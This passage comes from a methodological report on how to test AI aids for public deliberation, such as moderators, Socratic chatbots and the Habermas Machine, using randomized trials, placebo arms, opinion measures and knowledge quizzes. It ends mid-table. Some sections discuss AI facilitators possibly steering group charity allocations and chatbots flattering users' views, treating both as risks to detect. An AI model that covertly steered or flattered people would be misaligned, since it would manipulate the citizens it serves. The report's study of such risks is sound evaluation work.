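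Randomization identifies both of these differences as effects of the moderator, which prevents 4 uncivil messages per group and raises acceptance by 2 points. Randomization does not establish that greater civility raised acceptance, because the moderator's restatements may also have raised it by helping people understand the plan.

Fresh and Shin discuss treating the assignment as an instrument, something that shifts civility at random. Dividing the effect on acceptance by the effect on civility gives 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5 points of acceptance for each uncivil message prevented. This figure is right only if the moderator affects acceptance solely through civility and never makes a group less civil. If clearer restatements account for 1.5 of the 2 points, the true figure is 0.5 ÷ 4 = 0.125. The second assumption is also doubtful, because some residents will get ruder when software tells them to calm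 down. Even when both assumptions hold, the estimate describes only the groups whose civility the moderator changed.

Alternatively, each time the software detects a hostile message, it could decide at random whether to post a reminder. This would identify the effect of a reminder at such moments, although a group with ten hostile messages would contribute ten random assignments and a calm group would contribute none. Fresh and Shin also suggest limiting the AI to a small set of fixed messages, so that similar situations recur often enough to compare, though this makes the experiment somewhat less realistic.

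A developer deciding whether to keep the reminders would want the coin-flip design. The city is deciding whether to buy the whole moderator, so it needs the policy effect. It can't get this by adding up the effects of single reminders, because a tenth reminder may annoy people whom the first one helped.

### Five possible results for one moderator

The effect of a policy is always relative to an alternative. Suppose residents with the AI moderator average 56 out of 100 on a test of how well they can explain the other side's reasons. The table shows invented averages under five other conditions.

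| Compared with | Average there | Difference | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discussion, surveys only | 40 | +16 | The whole event, including the briefing, the talk and the AI |
| Unaided deliberation | 52 | +4 | Adding the AI to the discussion |
| Placebo AI | 53 | +3 | The AI's moderating, beyond the presence of an AI |
| Human facilitator | 58 | −2 | Replacing a person with the software |
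| Another model with the same instructions | 55 | +1 | The choice of model |

A vendor could truthfully advertise the 16-point gain. The climate poll made this kind of comparison, since its controls only answered questionnaires. A city that will hold the discussions anyway should care most about the 4-point gain, and one that already pays facilitators should look at the 2-point loss.

Comparing the software with human facilitators is hard because facilitators differ in patience and tone, learn from one session to the next, and get tired, as Fresh and Shin point out. If two facilitators lead all fifty comparison groups, the city will learn only how the software compares with those two people. It would do better to hire more facilitators from the pool it would normally use and assign them to groups at random.

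Li and colleagues show how much a well-chosen extra arm can add. Before the group discussion, some participants talked with the questioning chatbot for seven minutes, others spent seven minutes answering the same three questions in writing, and the rest watched an unrelated seven-minute video. The chatbot groups had better discussions than the video groups by 0.31 standard deviations, and better ones than the writing groups by 0.27. The writing groups therefore did only about 0.04 better than the video groups, so the questions alone are unlikely to explain the chatbot's effect, and the city probably couldn't get the same benefit by printing them on a sheet of paper. A comparison with the video alone could not have shown this. But no group talked with a chatbot that lacked the reflective questions, so some of the gain could come from chatting with an attentive AI about the policy.

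A placebo AI is an AI tool that interacts with participants but lacks the ingredient under test. Researchers have used quite different placebos. Hruschka and Appel (2026) compared two chatbots that argued against participants' political views with one that chatted about an unrelated, non-political topic. People who heard counterarguments ended up with less extreme views. This comparison controls for the effect of talking to a chatbot, but not for the effect of spending several minutes thinking about gun regulation or aid to Ukraine.

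A control can also push participants in the opposite direction from the treatment. *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* reports an experiment with 811 people in which the control chatbot confirmed participants' existing views. Polarization over American support for Ukraine was about 20 percentage points lower with the depolarizing chatbot than with the control. If the control chatbot increased polarization by 5 points, the depolarizing one reduced it by only 15. Readers need an exact description of the control to tell whether this happened.

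Demanding controls create the reverse problem. In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), participants either argued with an AI or did a writing task without one. Their average ratings of mental effort were 7.02 out of 9 for the AI task and 6.41 for the writing task, and the researchers warn against treating the writing as a trivial placebo. A chatbot that does no better than a demanding writing task may still do much better than what people would ordinarily do.

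More experiments should also compare AI tools with a fixed message. Argyle and colleagues (2025) tested four AI persuasion strategies, some of which tailored the message to the person or involved a back-and-forth exchange. All four changed attitudes, but the tailored and interactive ones had little more effect than a single generic message. This result may not carry over from persuasion to moderation, but a city could test whether it does by showing some groups the same three reminders at set times. If the reminders worked as well as the AI moderator, the city would not need a language model.

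### Five reasoning arms and three payments

The most careful set of comparison arms for an AI deliberation aid comes from a trial on deliberation.io, the platform that Washington, D.C. later used at its town hall. Braley and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the impact of AI-powered reasoning in deliberative processes*, registered a plan to recruit 1,500 people online. Participants would write a comment on whether people with mental illnesses should be allowed to buy firearms, and vote on other comments. The plan assigned each person at random to one of five conditions:

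- **Socratic dialogue.** A language model asks open-ended questions about the person's argument and offers no answers or opinions.
- **Reflective paragraph.** The person writes four or five sentences in support of their view, without AI.
- **Emotion regulation.** A language model asks about the person's feelings on the issue and suggests ways to manage them.
- **Grammar correction.** A language model corrects spelling, grammar and phrasing but doesn't comment on the argument. This is the placebo AI.
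- **Waiting.** The person waits two minutes for a page to load.

Each comparison arm addresses a rival explanation. If Socratic dialogue beats waiting, the cause might be the act of writing, so the plan includes an arm in which participants write a paragraph. If dialogue also beats the paragraph, the cause might be the novelty of using an AI, so another arm has an AI correct participants' grammar. The emotional arm addresses the possibility that the effect comes from people calming down.

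However, the placebo, grammar correction, could plausibly improve the clarity of comments, which raters score along with coherence and depth. To show a benefit on clarity, Socratic dialogue would have to improve it more than grammar correction does.

The experiment also randomly assigned participants to one of three payment conditions. One third could earn an extra dollar if their comment ranked in the top quarter for thoughtfulness. Another third could enter a lottery with a 10 percent chance of $10 on the same terms, and the rest got no bonus. Crossing the five reasoning conditions with the three payment conditions gives 15 groups of about 100 people, with about 300 people per reasoning condition and 500 per payment condition.

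The size of these groups limits what the trial can detect. For two arms of *n* people each, the smallest true difference that a trial has an 80 percent chance of detecting, at the usual 5 percent significance level, is roughly

2.8 × σ × √(2/n)

where σ is the standard deviation of the outcome. In a pilot, the thoughtfulness score, which runs from 0 to 6, had a standard deviation of about 2.28. With 300 people per arm the formula gives 0.52 points, near the top of the range of 0.3 to 0.55 that Braley and colleagues calculated. For changes of position, they expected to detect differences of 6 to 10 percentage points. Two single cells of 100 people would need to differ by about 0.9 points. The trial is therefore a reasonable test of whether Socratic dialogue helps on average, and a poor one of whether it helps more when people are paid.

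Braley and colleagues planned to compare each treatment with the controls separately or pooled, depending on tests of whether the controls were equivalent. Keeping the controls separate would be clearer. A pooled control would combine waiting, writing and grammar correction, a mix no city would offer, and with arms of 300, the tests can miss an important difference between the controls.

### What Socratic dialogue changed

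*Beyond argumentation* (Enríquez, 2025) reports two experiments on the platform with 5,000 participants in total. In the experiment on mental illness and guns, people with extreme positions became significantly more moderate after Socratic dialogue than after reflective writing, emotion regulation or grammar correction. The other experiment, on abortion, handgun regulation and voter identification, compared Socratic dialogue only with grammar correction. Participants with extreme positions again became more moderate, and they also gave more to causes associated with the other party and endorsed fewer extreme comments.

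The effect was largest on abortion, where the two parties had agreed most at the start. It was concentrated among people who began with little confidence in their view, readily took cues from political leaders and seldom dealt with the other party. A month later it had persisted in some respects but not others, and it had barely spread to issues the dialogue hadn't covered. Participants felt equally in control of their opinions in every condition, which is reassuring, though people can feel in control while a tool is steering them.

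Enríquez also analyzed the transcripts and concluded that moderation came from considering other perspectives and that better arguments played no role. That conclusion concerns a feature of the conversation, D, but the lottery assigned only the policy. People who are inclined to moderate may also be the ones who mention the other side's concerns when a chatbot questions them, just as trolls produced the uncivil conversations. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) draws partly on this work to suggest that fostering humility may matter more than supplying better arguments. Neither experiment can support that comparison, because neither had an arm in which the AI supplied arguments.

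The registration has two primary outcomes: the thoughtfulness of each person's main comment, and movement toward the middle. *Beyond argumentation* emphasizes the movement, but *DELIBERATION.IO* (Pei, Enríquez and colleagues) describes a large experiment in which Socratic dialogue had substantial effects on both positions and thoughtfulness, compared with a list of controls that matches the registered arms. Both accounts can be true, because a dialogue could improve people's comments and moderate their positions without the better comments causing the moderation. But someone who reads only about the mechanism could easily conclude that argument quality never improved.

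The outcome definitions also vary. Braley and colleagues registered a thoughtfulness score with three components, while the score that Pei and colleagues plot adds a fourth, diversity. For positions, the registration specifies the absolute change on a scale from −5 to +5. Taken literally, this scores a move from 2 to 5 the same as a move from 5 to 2, although only the second is a compromise. The calculation of detectable effects instead uses a yes-or-no measure of compromise. The public plan therefore leaves several ways to score the same data, and readers should look for results under each, though none of this shows that anyone picked outcomes to suit the results.

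### Registered after the listed start

Registration is supposed to prevent such doubts by fixing the plan before researchers collect the data. Braley and colleagues registered their trial with the American Economic Association on February 26, 2025. The registry entry lists a start date of February 1 and an intervention running from February 6 to February 28, so by those dates the experiment was nearly over when they registered it.

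The AEA RCT Registry's *Registration Guidelines* call a trial "pre-registered" only if it was registered before the intervention started. *Trial registration*, guidance from J-PAL, a research network that runs many randomized trials, uses the same definition but lets researchers file the detailed analysis plan as late as the start of data analysis. Enríquez describes both experiments as preregistered. Judging by the listed dates, the one on mental illness and guns was registered too late to meet that definition, though it may have met J-PAL's later deadline for analysis plans.

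The entry gives no explanation. The dates may be forecasts that nobody corrected, since in August 2025 the entry still listed the trial as in development and the intervention as incomplete. If recruitment actually began in March, there is no problem. The team may also have filed a dated plan elsewhere. The researchers could settle the question by publishing the date of the first participant's session.

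The second experiment is harder to check. According to the AEA RCT Registry (2025), an update on August 1 added a planned sample of 4,000 people, 2,000 in each of two conditions, but the public description still covers only the debate on mental illness and guns. Without the full analysis plan, which is not public, readers can't tell whether the researchers expected the effect to be largest for abortion.

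### What to freeze and what to log

Even a perfectly registered trial is hard to interpret if the tool changes partway through. Suppose the city's vendor updates the model at the halfway point, and the old version raises scores by 6 points while the new one has no effect. The trial's estimate will be about 3 points, which is not the effect of either version. As long as moderated and unaided groups meet during the same weeks, that estimate is a fair average for the period, but the city can no longer buy the version that worked.

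Fresh and Shin think updates are one of several ways a policy can fail to stay fixed. An AI that remembers earlier conversations might learn which arguments work on skeptics and use them on later participants. The treatment for the last group would then depend on who was in the first. Researchers should switch off memory between groups and stop the tool from learning during the trial. If the tool looks up documents, they should also freeze the collection it searches.

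The same model with the same instructions can reply differently each time, so the transcripts will vary even if everything is kept fixed. The range of likely replies, however, needs to stay the same. A simple check would be to save twenty excerpts from pilot discussions and have the model respond to them every morning of the trial. A sudden change in the replies would suggest that something had changed at the vendor's end, even if the vendor hadn't announced it.

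Published descriptions of the treatment vary in how much they would help another team repeat it. Li and colleagues name the exact model, gemma-4-31b-it, and its reasoning setting, and they print the instructions. The chatbot had no web search, so it told people who asked for facts to look them up themselves. The model is openly available, so another team can keep a copy and run it years later. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* identifies its model as GPT-5.1, used with custom instructions and a set of rules for moving the dialogue along. That model runs on OpenAI's servers, so another team could repeat the treatment only while OpenAI offers that version. The public registration of the deliberation.io trial refers only to a large language model, without naming it.

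The deliberation.io software makes some of the record-keeping easier. Pei and colleagues store the whole layout of a deliberation in one configuration file that other researchers can reuse, and they save the chat histories. Their printed example has no AI component, so it doesn't show whether the file also records the model version.

For the transport trial, a sufficient record would include:

- the exact model version, the full instructions and every setting, including any limit on the length or timing of messages;
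- the rules for when the moderator speaks, such as the score of 70 that Córdova and colleagues used as their threshold;
- every message with its time, and every occasion on which the software considered a message and didn't send it;
- the start and end of each outage, the groups affected, and anything staff did about it;
- the date and content of any change, including urgent repairs.

Researchers can easily overlook the messages that the software did not send, but without a record of them, they can't tell a calm group that needed no reminder from a hostile group whose moderator had stopped working. If the moderator fails for twenty minutes in four groups, those groups stay in the AI arm, as do groups that mute it. The log then shows whether a disappointing result came from a moderator that didn't help or from one that was often inactive.

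## Is a change of opinion, or more agreement, a sign of better deliberation?

Trials of AI deliberation aids often report changes in opinion because opinions are easy to measure, but it is much harder to say which changes are improvements. Suppose the city's AI moderator ran as intended, and support for the bus lanes rose by three points more in the moderated groups than in the unaided ones. The transport department would be pleased, and opponents of the plan would suspect the moderator of taking sides, but the result would be equally consistent with both reactions.

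### Four descriptions of the same answers

Let x<sub>i</sub> be resident *i*'s rating of the bus lanes before the discussion, on a scale from 0 to 10, and y<sub>i</sub> the rating afterwards.

- **Net change** is the average of y<sub>i</sub> − x<sub>i</sub>, so moves in opposite directions cancel.
- **Gross change** is the average of |y<sub>i</sub> − x<sub>i</sub>|, which counts every move regardless of direction.
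- **Convergence** is a fall in the spread of answers, usually measured by the standard deviation.
- **Polarization** often means a rise in that spread, or in the gap between two parties. *Group* polarization means something else, namely that a group moves further in the direction it already leaned.

If three people in a group of six move up two points and the other three move down two, the net change is 0 and the gross change is 2. The table shows three quite different discussions that fit this description.

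| What happened | Before | After | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two sides met in the middle | 3, 3, 3, 7, 7, 7 | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 2 → 0 |
| The two sides swapped positions | 4, 4, 4, 6, 6, 6 | 6, 6, 6, 4, 4, 4 | 1 → 1 |
| The two sides moved apart | 3, 3, 3, 7, 7, 7 | 1, 1, 1, 9, 9, 9 | 2 → 4 |

Convergence and group polarization can also happen together. If a group goes from 6, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8 to 8, 8, 8, 9, 9, 9, its standard deviation falls from 0.8 to 0.5 while its average rises from 7 to 8.5. The members agree more with one another but are further from the rest of the city.

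As in the Manchester poll, gross change includes answers that would have changed anyway. If nobody changes their mind, but each answer varies randomly around the person's real opinion with a standard deviation of one point, the average gross change will still be 2/√π, or about 1.1 points. A gross change therefore means little until researchers subtract the gross change in a comparison group.

### Considered views and pressured ones

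The argument for measuring opinion change is that deliberation is meant to inform people's opinions. Residents' first reactions to a transport plan depend on what they happen to know about it. If they read a briefing, hear from a neighbor who depends on the bus, question an engineer, and then all repeat their original answers, it is fair to ask whether the deliberation achieved anything. The argument for measuring agreement is that a council can act more easily on a recommendation most residents accept than on a list of their differences.

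Poor deliberation can also change opinions or produce agreement. People can be swayed by a persuasive chatbot, by being outnumbered five to one by people who seem confident, or by a moderator that summarizes one side's arguments slightly better than the other's. Good deliberation can also leave opinions unchanged. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) gave one person in each divisive online conversation a rephrasing assistant. Their partners reported better conversations, and both people became more willing to let political opponents express and advocate their views. Participants' policy positions did not change, so a trial that measured only those positions would have missed these improvements.

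A defender of opinion change could reply that only changes made for good reasons should count. That standard seems right to me, but using it means abandoning opinion change as a measure, because researchers would have to examine people's reasons and would learn nothing more from whether they changed their minds.

### How the Habermas Machine chooses a statement

Much of the evidence on agreement comes from the Habermas Machine, the system that drafts group statements from private opinions. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with 5,734 participants in the United Kingdom, but 2,473 of them supplied training data, so each comparison includes far fewer people.

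Participants usually worked in groups of five, and their opinions averaged 65 words. A language model with 70 billion parameters wrote 16 candidate statements at a time, and a smaller model, the reward model, predicted how each person would rank them. The machine combined these predictions using the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares candidates in pairs and keeps near-identical ones from splitting the vote. To revise a statement, the machine repeated the procedure with the group's critiques as extra input.

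The reward model gives each statement *s* a score r<sub>i</sub>(s) for person *i*. The researchers trained it on real rankings, using the assumption that

P(person *i* prefers *s* to *s′*) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(r<sub>i</sub>(s) − r<sub>i</sub>(s′))</sup>)

Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, and a 2-point lead gives about 88 percent. The machine therefore searches for text that the members will endorse. It doesn't check facts, and it wasn't trained to change minds.

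To compare the machine with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to act as mediator, who earned a bonus for each statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 percent of the time. The machine's statements were longer (an average of 126 words against 105), but participants still agreed with them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. The mediators were amateurs, and neither they nor the machine received critiques in this experiment, so the result is weak evidence about how the machine compares with professional facilitators. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at summarizing the opinions fairly or including the minority's view.

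The critiques helped. In a separate experiment with 245 people, groups ranked revisions that used their critiques above revisions by a version of the machine that was not given the critiques. This is a good control because everyone had put in the same effort.

### Eight points of convergence

Participants also rated their own position on each question before and after the session. The agreement index is the percentage of the group on the larger side minus the percentage on the smaller, so a split of four to one scores 80 − 20 = 60. The index rose by 8.6, 9.3 and 5.9 points in three cohorts totalling 1,692 people. In the first cohort, unanimity rose from 22.8 to 38.6 percent. If nobody in a group of five is neutral, each person who switches to the larger side adds 40 points, so an eight-point rise amounts to about one person switching in every five discussions.

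Reading other people's opinions might have been enough to cause this. The researchers recruited another 372 people, who rated one another's opinions instead of group statements, and their index didn't change (−0.5 points). That is useful evidence against this explanation, but these people were recruited separately and also skipped the critique stage. They couldn't reply to one another, so they were not doing what this report calls unaided deliberation. A discussion without the machine might have produced more or less convergence than the machine did.

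The AI may not have been necessary for this convergence. In an exploratory analysis, Tessler and colleagues found similar convergence in the rounds where the human mediator's statement won. Those rounds are a selected set, but they suggest that the procedure, in which people submit views privately and then consider a shared draft, may have caused the convergence.

Conformity is harder to rule out. The initial majority grew in 29 to 32 percent of rounds and the minority in 20 to 26 percent. Groups that saw more majority-leaning statements did not move further toward the majority (p = 0.37), so the researchers infer that the content of the statements changed people's opinions. But even a perfectly balanced statement can show a dissenter that most of the group disagrees. The statements did reflect dissenting opinions. Minorities made up 29 percent of the groups on average, and their opinions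 received a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones.

### The same nine questions in every group

In the virtual citizens' assembly, 200 people discussed the same nine questions in separate groups, so researchers could see whether the groups' opinions moved in the same direction.

Opinions shifted on five questions, according to an exploratory analysis. Agreement with reducing the prison population rose from 60 to 75 percent, and agreement with making asylum easier rose from 39 to 51 percent. The evidence was weaker for shifts toward encouraging national pride, raising the minimum wage and reaching net zero emissions. Opinions on Brexit didn't change.

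Habermas proposed that people who reason together under ideal conditions will come to agree. These results are consistent with that, but they could also arise if the single model writing for every group leaned slightly toward shorter prison sentences. The researchers tested for such a lean by checking whether groups that received more statements on the "agree" side moved further toward agreement. The estimate was 0.11 with a standard error of 0.07 (p = 0.15), which is compatible with no influence and also with a fair amount. Randomly assigning some groups to discuss the nine questions without the machine would have been a much better test.

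### Is broad endorsement an achievement?

In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, the technology researcher Henrik Skaug Sætra objects that maximizing agreement is not deliberation. Participants never meet, so they have no chance to build trust or work through a conflict, and the experiments did not measure whether their respect for one another grew. Sætra also worries that people will question a statement less if they think a machine is neutral. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarizes a related criticism by Volpe, who argues that Habermas himself did not treat consensus as a goal that organizers should steer a discussion toward.

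Tessler and colleagues answer part of this in their 2026 assessment of the machine. They use "common ground" in the linguistic sense of what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, whether or not they deeply believe it. In that sense, a good statement might say that the group wants faster buses but disagrees about parking charges. Participants often reported learning about other viewpoints and almost never reported feeling unwanted pressure. These are self-reports, though, and participants can learn about a view without respecting the person who holds it.

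The researchers also acknowledge that they deliberately left the quality of information out of the design. They don't know whether people would participate in good faith with real political stakes, and they note that someone who understood the system could misstate an opinion to move the statement toward their own view. They expect that optimizing for endorsement in very large groups might produce short, bland statements. Bland statements are a problem for measurement even in small groups. Nearly everyone in the transport trial would endorse a statement that the council should consider the needs of all road users, even though it would be no use to the council.

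### Agreement when agreement pays

The charity allocation trials by Parisi and colleagues included discussions without a facilitator, and they show how a task can make agreement uninformative. In the first study, 204 people in 68 groups of three tried facilitators built on three different models. In the second, 675 people in 225 groups had one round with a facilitator that summarized, one with a facilitator that looked for problems such as uneven participation, and one with no facilitator, in random order. Members privately divided each round's budget among three charities before and after the discussion. The total at stake was $7,200.

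The primary outcome was the change in consensus, based on Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − D<sub>o</sub>/D<sub>e</sub>

Here D<sub>o</sub> is the disagreement among members about the same charity, and D<sub>e</sub> is the disagreement expected if their numbers were shuffled among the charities. The researchers rescaled the agreement score so that 100 means identical allocations. The table gives averages from the second study.

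| | No facilitator | Summarizing facilitator | Problem-spotting facilitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus before discussion | 51.8 | 50.4 | 51.1 |
| Consensus after discussion | 80.7 | 82.2 | 77.5 |
| Gain | 28.9 | 31.8 | 26.4 |
| "I felt heard and understood" (1–5) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Messages from participants | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Inequality (variance in turns within a group) | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |

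Neither facilitator significantly changed the gain in agreement. There was little room for one to help, because at least half of the unaided groups already agreed completely after their discussion (the median score was 100).

Participants had an incentive to agree, because the researchers had told them that groups with higher consensus would have more influence over where the money went. Someone who cared about eye care in India could gain by matching the other members' numbers, even if privately unconvinced. This incentive made the stakes real, but it also means that the final allocations mix what people believed with what they had reason to report. A city that wants to know whether residents came to agree should ask them privately, without rewarding agreement.

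The finding that facilitation felt more inclusive is also tentative. It is based on 196 comments in which people explained why they preferred a facilitator, but their ratings of how heard they felt were no higher in the facilitated rounds.

### Was the money really steered?

The most worrying result is that groups gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less with the problem-spotting facilitator than with none, and 3.8 points less with the summarizing one (p < 0.001). Based on the transcripts, Parisi and colleagues suspect that facilitators made unusual proposals seem more legitimate by repeating them. City officials would want to know about this effect even if every group agreed happily on the result.

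However, the researchers planned the study to test consensus, and they label the steering analysis exploratory. They used Welch's t-test, which compares two averages on the assumption that the observations are independent. They report no correction for the fact that three people discussed each allocation together. If the test counted individuals, and members of a group ended up with identical answers, three answers would contain only as much information as one. The correct standard error would then be √3, or about 1.7, times larger. A result exactly at p = 0.001 would become one at about p = 0.06. (The true p-values may be far below 0.001, in which case the finding could survive.)

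Nine charities and two facilitators also allow 18 comparisons, about one of which would reach p < 0.05 by chance alone. The researchers report no correction for this either. A simple correction would require p < 0.003, and the published result meets that threshold as long as the grouping problem is small. The comparison also uses allocations made after discussion, so it may include chance differences in what people favored beforehand.

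In the first study, participants appeared to give more to an animal welfare charity when Gemini facilitated. This adds less evidence than it seems to, because the study had no unaided rounds and the baseline must come from the other study's participants. Overall, the evidence makes steering a serious possibility, and a new trial could test it properly by naming the charities in advance and analyzing changes at the group level.

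### Past deliberative polls as a yardstick

If opinion change can be good or bad, perhaps researchers can compare it with change from a process they already trust. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses deliberative polls as that process. The researchers took 65 policy proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, on subjects including taxes, voting, climate and the design of chatbots. They recruited 4,088 Americans online and randomly assigned each to one of six AI models. Three quarters discussed a policy topic with the model, and the rest chatted about travel. The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average.

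For each proposal, the researchers compared the net change after the chats with the net change in the earlier poll. Proposals that had gained support in the polls tended to gain it in the chats too (p = 0.02 for the general political questions and p = 0.01 for those about chatbots). The travel group showed no significant association, but it was only a third as large, so its averages were noisier and a real association would have been harder to detect.

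Individual answers moved by 0.94 points on the political questions and 1.30 on the chatbot questions, on a scale from 0 to 10. These are gross changes, and ordinary random variation of about one point in each answer could account for much of them. The comparison of net changes is more informative because random variation mostly cancels out.

The polls also brought opinions closer together, which the chats did not. The standard deviation of opinions fell by 0.13 in the polls, but after the chats it rose by 0.11 on the political questions and 0.10 on the chatbot ones. The difference from the travel group was not quite significant (p = 0.07). The gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points in the polls but did not shrink in the chats. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may be more likely than political opponents to tell people what they want to hear, but they did not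 test this.

A match with the polls is some evidence that the influence was good, because a model that pushed people in arbitrary directions would not produce one. But the two sets of changes can be strongly correlated even when they differ in size and direction. Suppose polls moved support for four proposals by −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 point, and a chatbot moved it by 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2. The correlation would be 1, even though the chatbot's effect was a full point higher on every proposal and the first change went in the opposite direction.

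The match could also come from a shared slant. If the experts who wrote a poll's briefing materials and the texts used to train a chatbot favored the same policies, the poll and the chatbot would push people the same way whether or not those policies had the better arguments. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that organizers can't be completely neutral when they choose briefing materials. They also point out that polls go out of date, and that a chatbot's results might differ from a poll's because the chatbot gave people better information. For these reasons they advise against training models to match the polls, and recommend looking closely at individual cases where the results differ.

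The six models had similar effects on opinions, although participants liked some much better than others. They rated DeepSeek's model highly and GPT-5 poorly.

### Seeking consensus or adding a missing view

If agreement is sometimes a bad sign, an AI tool might help more by challenging it. *Consensus or Diversity?*, by Xia, Wang and colleagues, compared two AI tools in text discussions of Dutch climate policy. One summarized the conversation and looked for common ground. The other checked the conversation against profiles built from a survey of more than 12,000 people, chose a viewpoint that nobody in the discussion had expressed, and presented evidence for it.

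The researchers wanted to reduce group polarization, which has two standard explanations. People in a group that leans one way hear more arguments for that side, and they adjust their views to fit in. The tool that added viewpoints was meant to counter both, and most groups that used it became more moderate. With the consensus-seeking tool, two of the four groups moved further in the direction they already leaned. The shift was clearest in a group where three of the four members had opposed the policy at the start.

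Those four groups had only 16 participants, all students. Each group discussed one policy with each tool, so any difference between the tools could be due to the topics, home insulation and offshore wind. The researchers did not test the polarization results for statistical significance and call their findings descriptive. No group deliberated without a tool, so we can't tell whether the consensus-seeking tool made anything worse.

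The experiment still gives a reason to be careful about using agreement as an outcome measure. In a one-sided group, a consensus-seeking aid could raise the agreement score by getting the last dissenter to agree. Moderation is no better as a goal in itself, because a tool that argues against whatever the group believes will tend to make the group more moderate even when it was right.

### Primary outcomes and steering checks

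Whether researchers can use a measure of opinion as a trial's primary outcome, the one by which they judge success, depends on what the AI tool is meant to do.

| Measure | As a primary outcome | As a check |
|---|---|---|
| Net change on a policy | Unsuitable, since neither direction is better in itself | Does the aid push groups toward one option? |
| Gross change | Unsuitable, since persuasion and random wobble both raise it | Do people reconsider more than they do in unaided groups? |
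| Convergence | Suitable if the group has to reach a joint decision and members answer privately, with no reward for agreeing | Are minorities giving way to the initial majority? |
| Endorsement of a group statement | Suitable for a mediator that drafts statements, if raters also judge how much each statement says | Do minority members endorse it too? |
| Match with past deliberative polls | Unsuitable | Which shifts deserve a closer look? |

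The city's moderator is supposed to improve an advisory discussion in which residents are free to go on disagreeing, so none of these measures should be the trial's primary outcome. The city should still compare support for the bus lanes and the parking charges between the two arms, because many residents would not accept a moderator that improved the discussion but nudged it toward the transport department's plan.

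That check needs a large trial. With 300 residents in each arm and support near 50 percent, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference is about 8 points either side of the estimate. If answers before and after the discussion have a correlation of 0.8, adjusting for the earlier answers narrows this to about 5 points, but accounting for residents having deliberated in groups widens it again. The trial could easily miss a push as large as the biggest one in the charity study, so a result of "no significant steering" would not be very reassuring. The city should decide beforehand how large a shift it could tolerate, perhaps 3 points, and call the moderator neutral on an option only if the whole confidence interval lies within that limit. It would probably have to combine several events to get a narrow enough interval.

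## How can a trial tell whether participants learned anything?

Knowledge is a better candidate than opinion for a trial's primary outcome. People can reasonably disagree about whether residents should become more favorable to a bus lane plan, for example, but hardly anyone would want them to know less about it. However, quiz scores can rise without learning if participants guess correctly, remember the questions from an earlier quiz, or look up answers.

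### Writing the quiz

For the transport trial, the city would take its questions from the briefing, such as how many parking spaces the plan removes or what a parking permit will cost. Some should be easy and some hard. If 95 percent of residents can answer a question before they arrive, the AI moderator can barely raise that share.

In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave 1,463 California voters five multiple-choice questions about a measure on the November 2024 ballot. A random half could consult a chatbot that drew its answers from the official voter guide, and the rest could consult the guide itself. Two questions were basic, with answers in the guide's first page or two, and three were in-depth, with answers further on. On basic questions, people with the guide got 82 percent right and the chatbot made no difference. On in-depth questions, the chatbot raised the share of correct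 answers from 76 to 89 percent, a gain that a quiz of only basic questions would not have detected.

### Correcting for guesses

Someone who guesses blindly among four options is right a quarter of the time, so three wrong guesses imply about one lucky one. The standard correction uses this to estimate K, the number of people who really knew the answer:

K = R − W/(k − 1)

The number of people who knew an answer, rather than guessed it, can be estimated as R − W/(k − 1), where R is the number of right answers, W the number of wrong ones and k the number of options. *Using guess* (Sood, 2026) gives an example in which 30 of 100 people choose the right option out of four and 70 choose a wrong one. The estimate is 30 − 70/3, or about 7 people who knew the answer.

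Suppose 100 residents answer a four-option question about permit prices. Before the discussion, 40 are right and 60 are wrong. Afterwards, 64 are right and 36 are wrong. If residents who don't know the answer guess at random, we can expect one lucky guess for every three wrong answers. Subtracting the lucky guesses, the estimated number who know the answer rises from 40 − 20 = 20 to 64 − 12 = 52. The raw gain of 24 understates the corrected gain of 32 because more residents guessed correctly by luck before the discussion than after it.

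The correction matters most when participants in one arm are more willing to guess than those in the other. For example, talking with an AI might make people guess more without teaching them anything. The table shows this hypothetical case with 100 residents in each arm.

| | Unaided | AI moderator |
|---|---|---|
| Know the answer | 40 | 40 |
| Choose "don't know" | 40 | 0 |
| Guess correctly | 5 | 15 |
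| Guess wrongly | 15 | 45 |
| Raw score | 45 | 55 |
| Corrected score | 45 − 15/3 = 40 | 55 − 45/3 = 40 |

The raw scores show a 10-point benefit that doesn't exist. (If nobody in either arm chooses "don't know", the correction multiplies the difference and its standard error by the same 4/3, so it cannot make an unclear result clear.)

The formula assumes that people either know the answer or guess at random. It treats a resident who confidently believes a false rumor about permit prices as an unlucky guesser, and subtracts a third of a point to offset lucky guesses even though the resident wasn't guessing. Cor and Sood (2016), in *Guessing and Forgetting*, developed a more flexible model that assumes people don't lose knowledge over a short period. Using data from deliberative polls, they estimated that participants had learned about 13 percent more than the raw scores suggested. With this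 model, the apparent gap between men's and women's learning disappeared.

Survey researchers disagree about whether to offer "don't know" as an answer. Mondak has argued against it, saying that cautious people will choose it even when they partly know the answer. Sturgis, Allum and Smith tested this in *An experiment on the measurement of political knowledge in surveys* (2007) by asking people who had chosen "don't know" for their best guess. The guesses were statistically no better than chance, which is a good reason to offer the option and count it as not knowing. Ash and colleagues offered two versions, which helps to separate people who hadn't found the information they needed from people who couldn't work out the answer.

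### When the first quiz does the teaching

A resident who can't answer a quiz question about permit prices before the event may listen for the answer during it. If both arms take the first quiz, this raises scores in both and mostly cancels out when the arms are compared. But it won't cancel out if residents with an AI use it to find the answers to questions they missed. Researchers can detect this by excusing a random half of each arm from the first quiz, which is called a Solomon four-group design. The table shows invented scores on the final quiz.

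| | Unaided | AI tool | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
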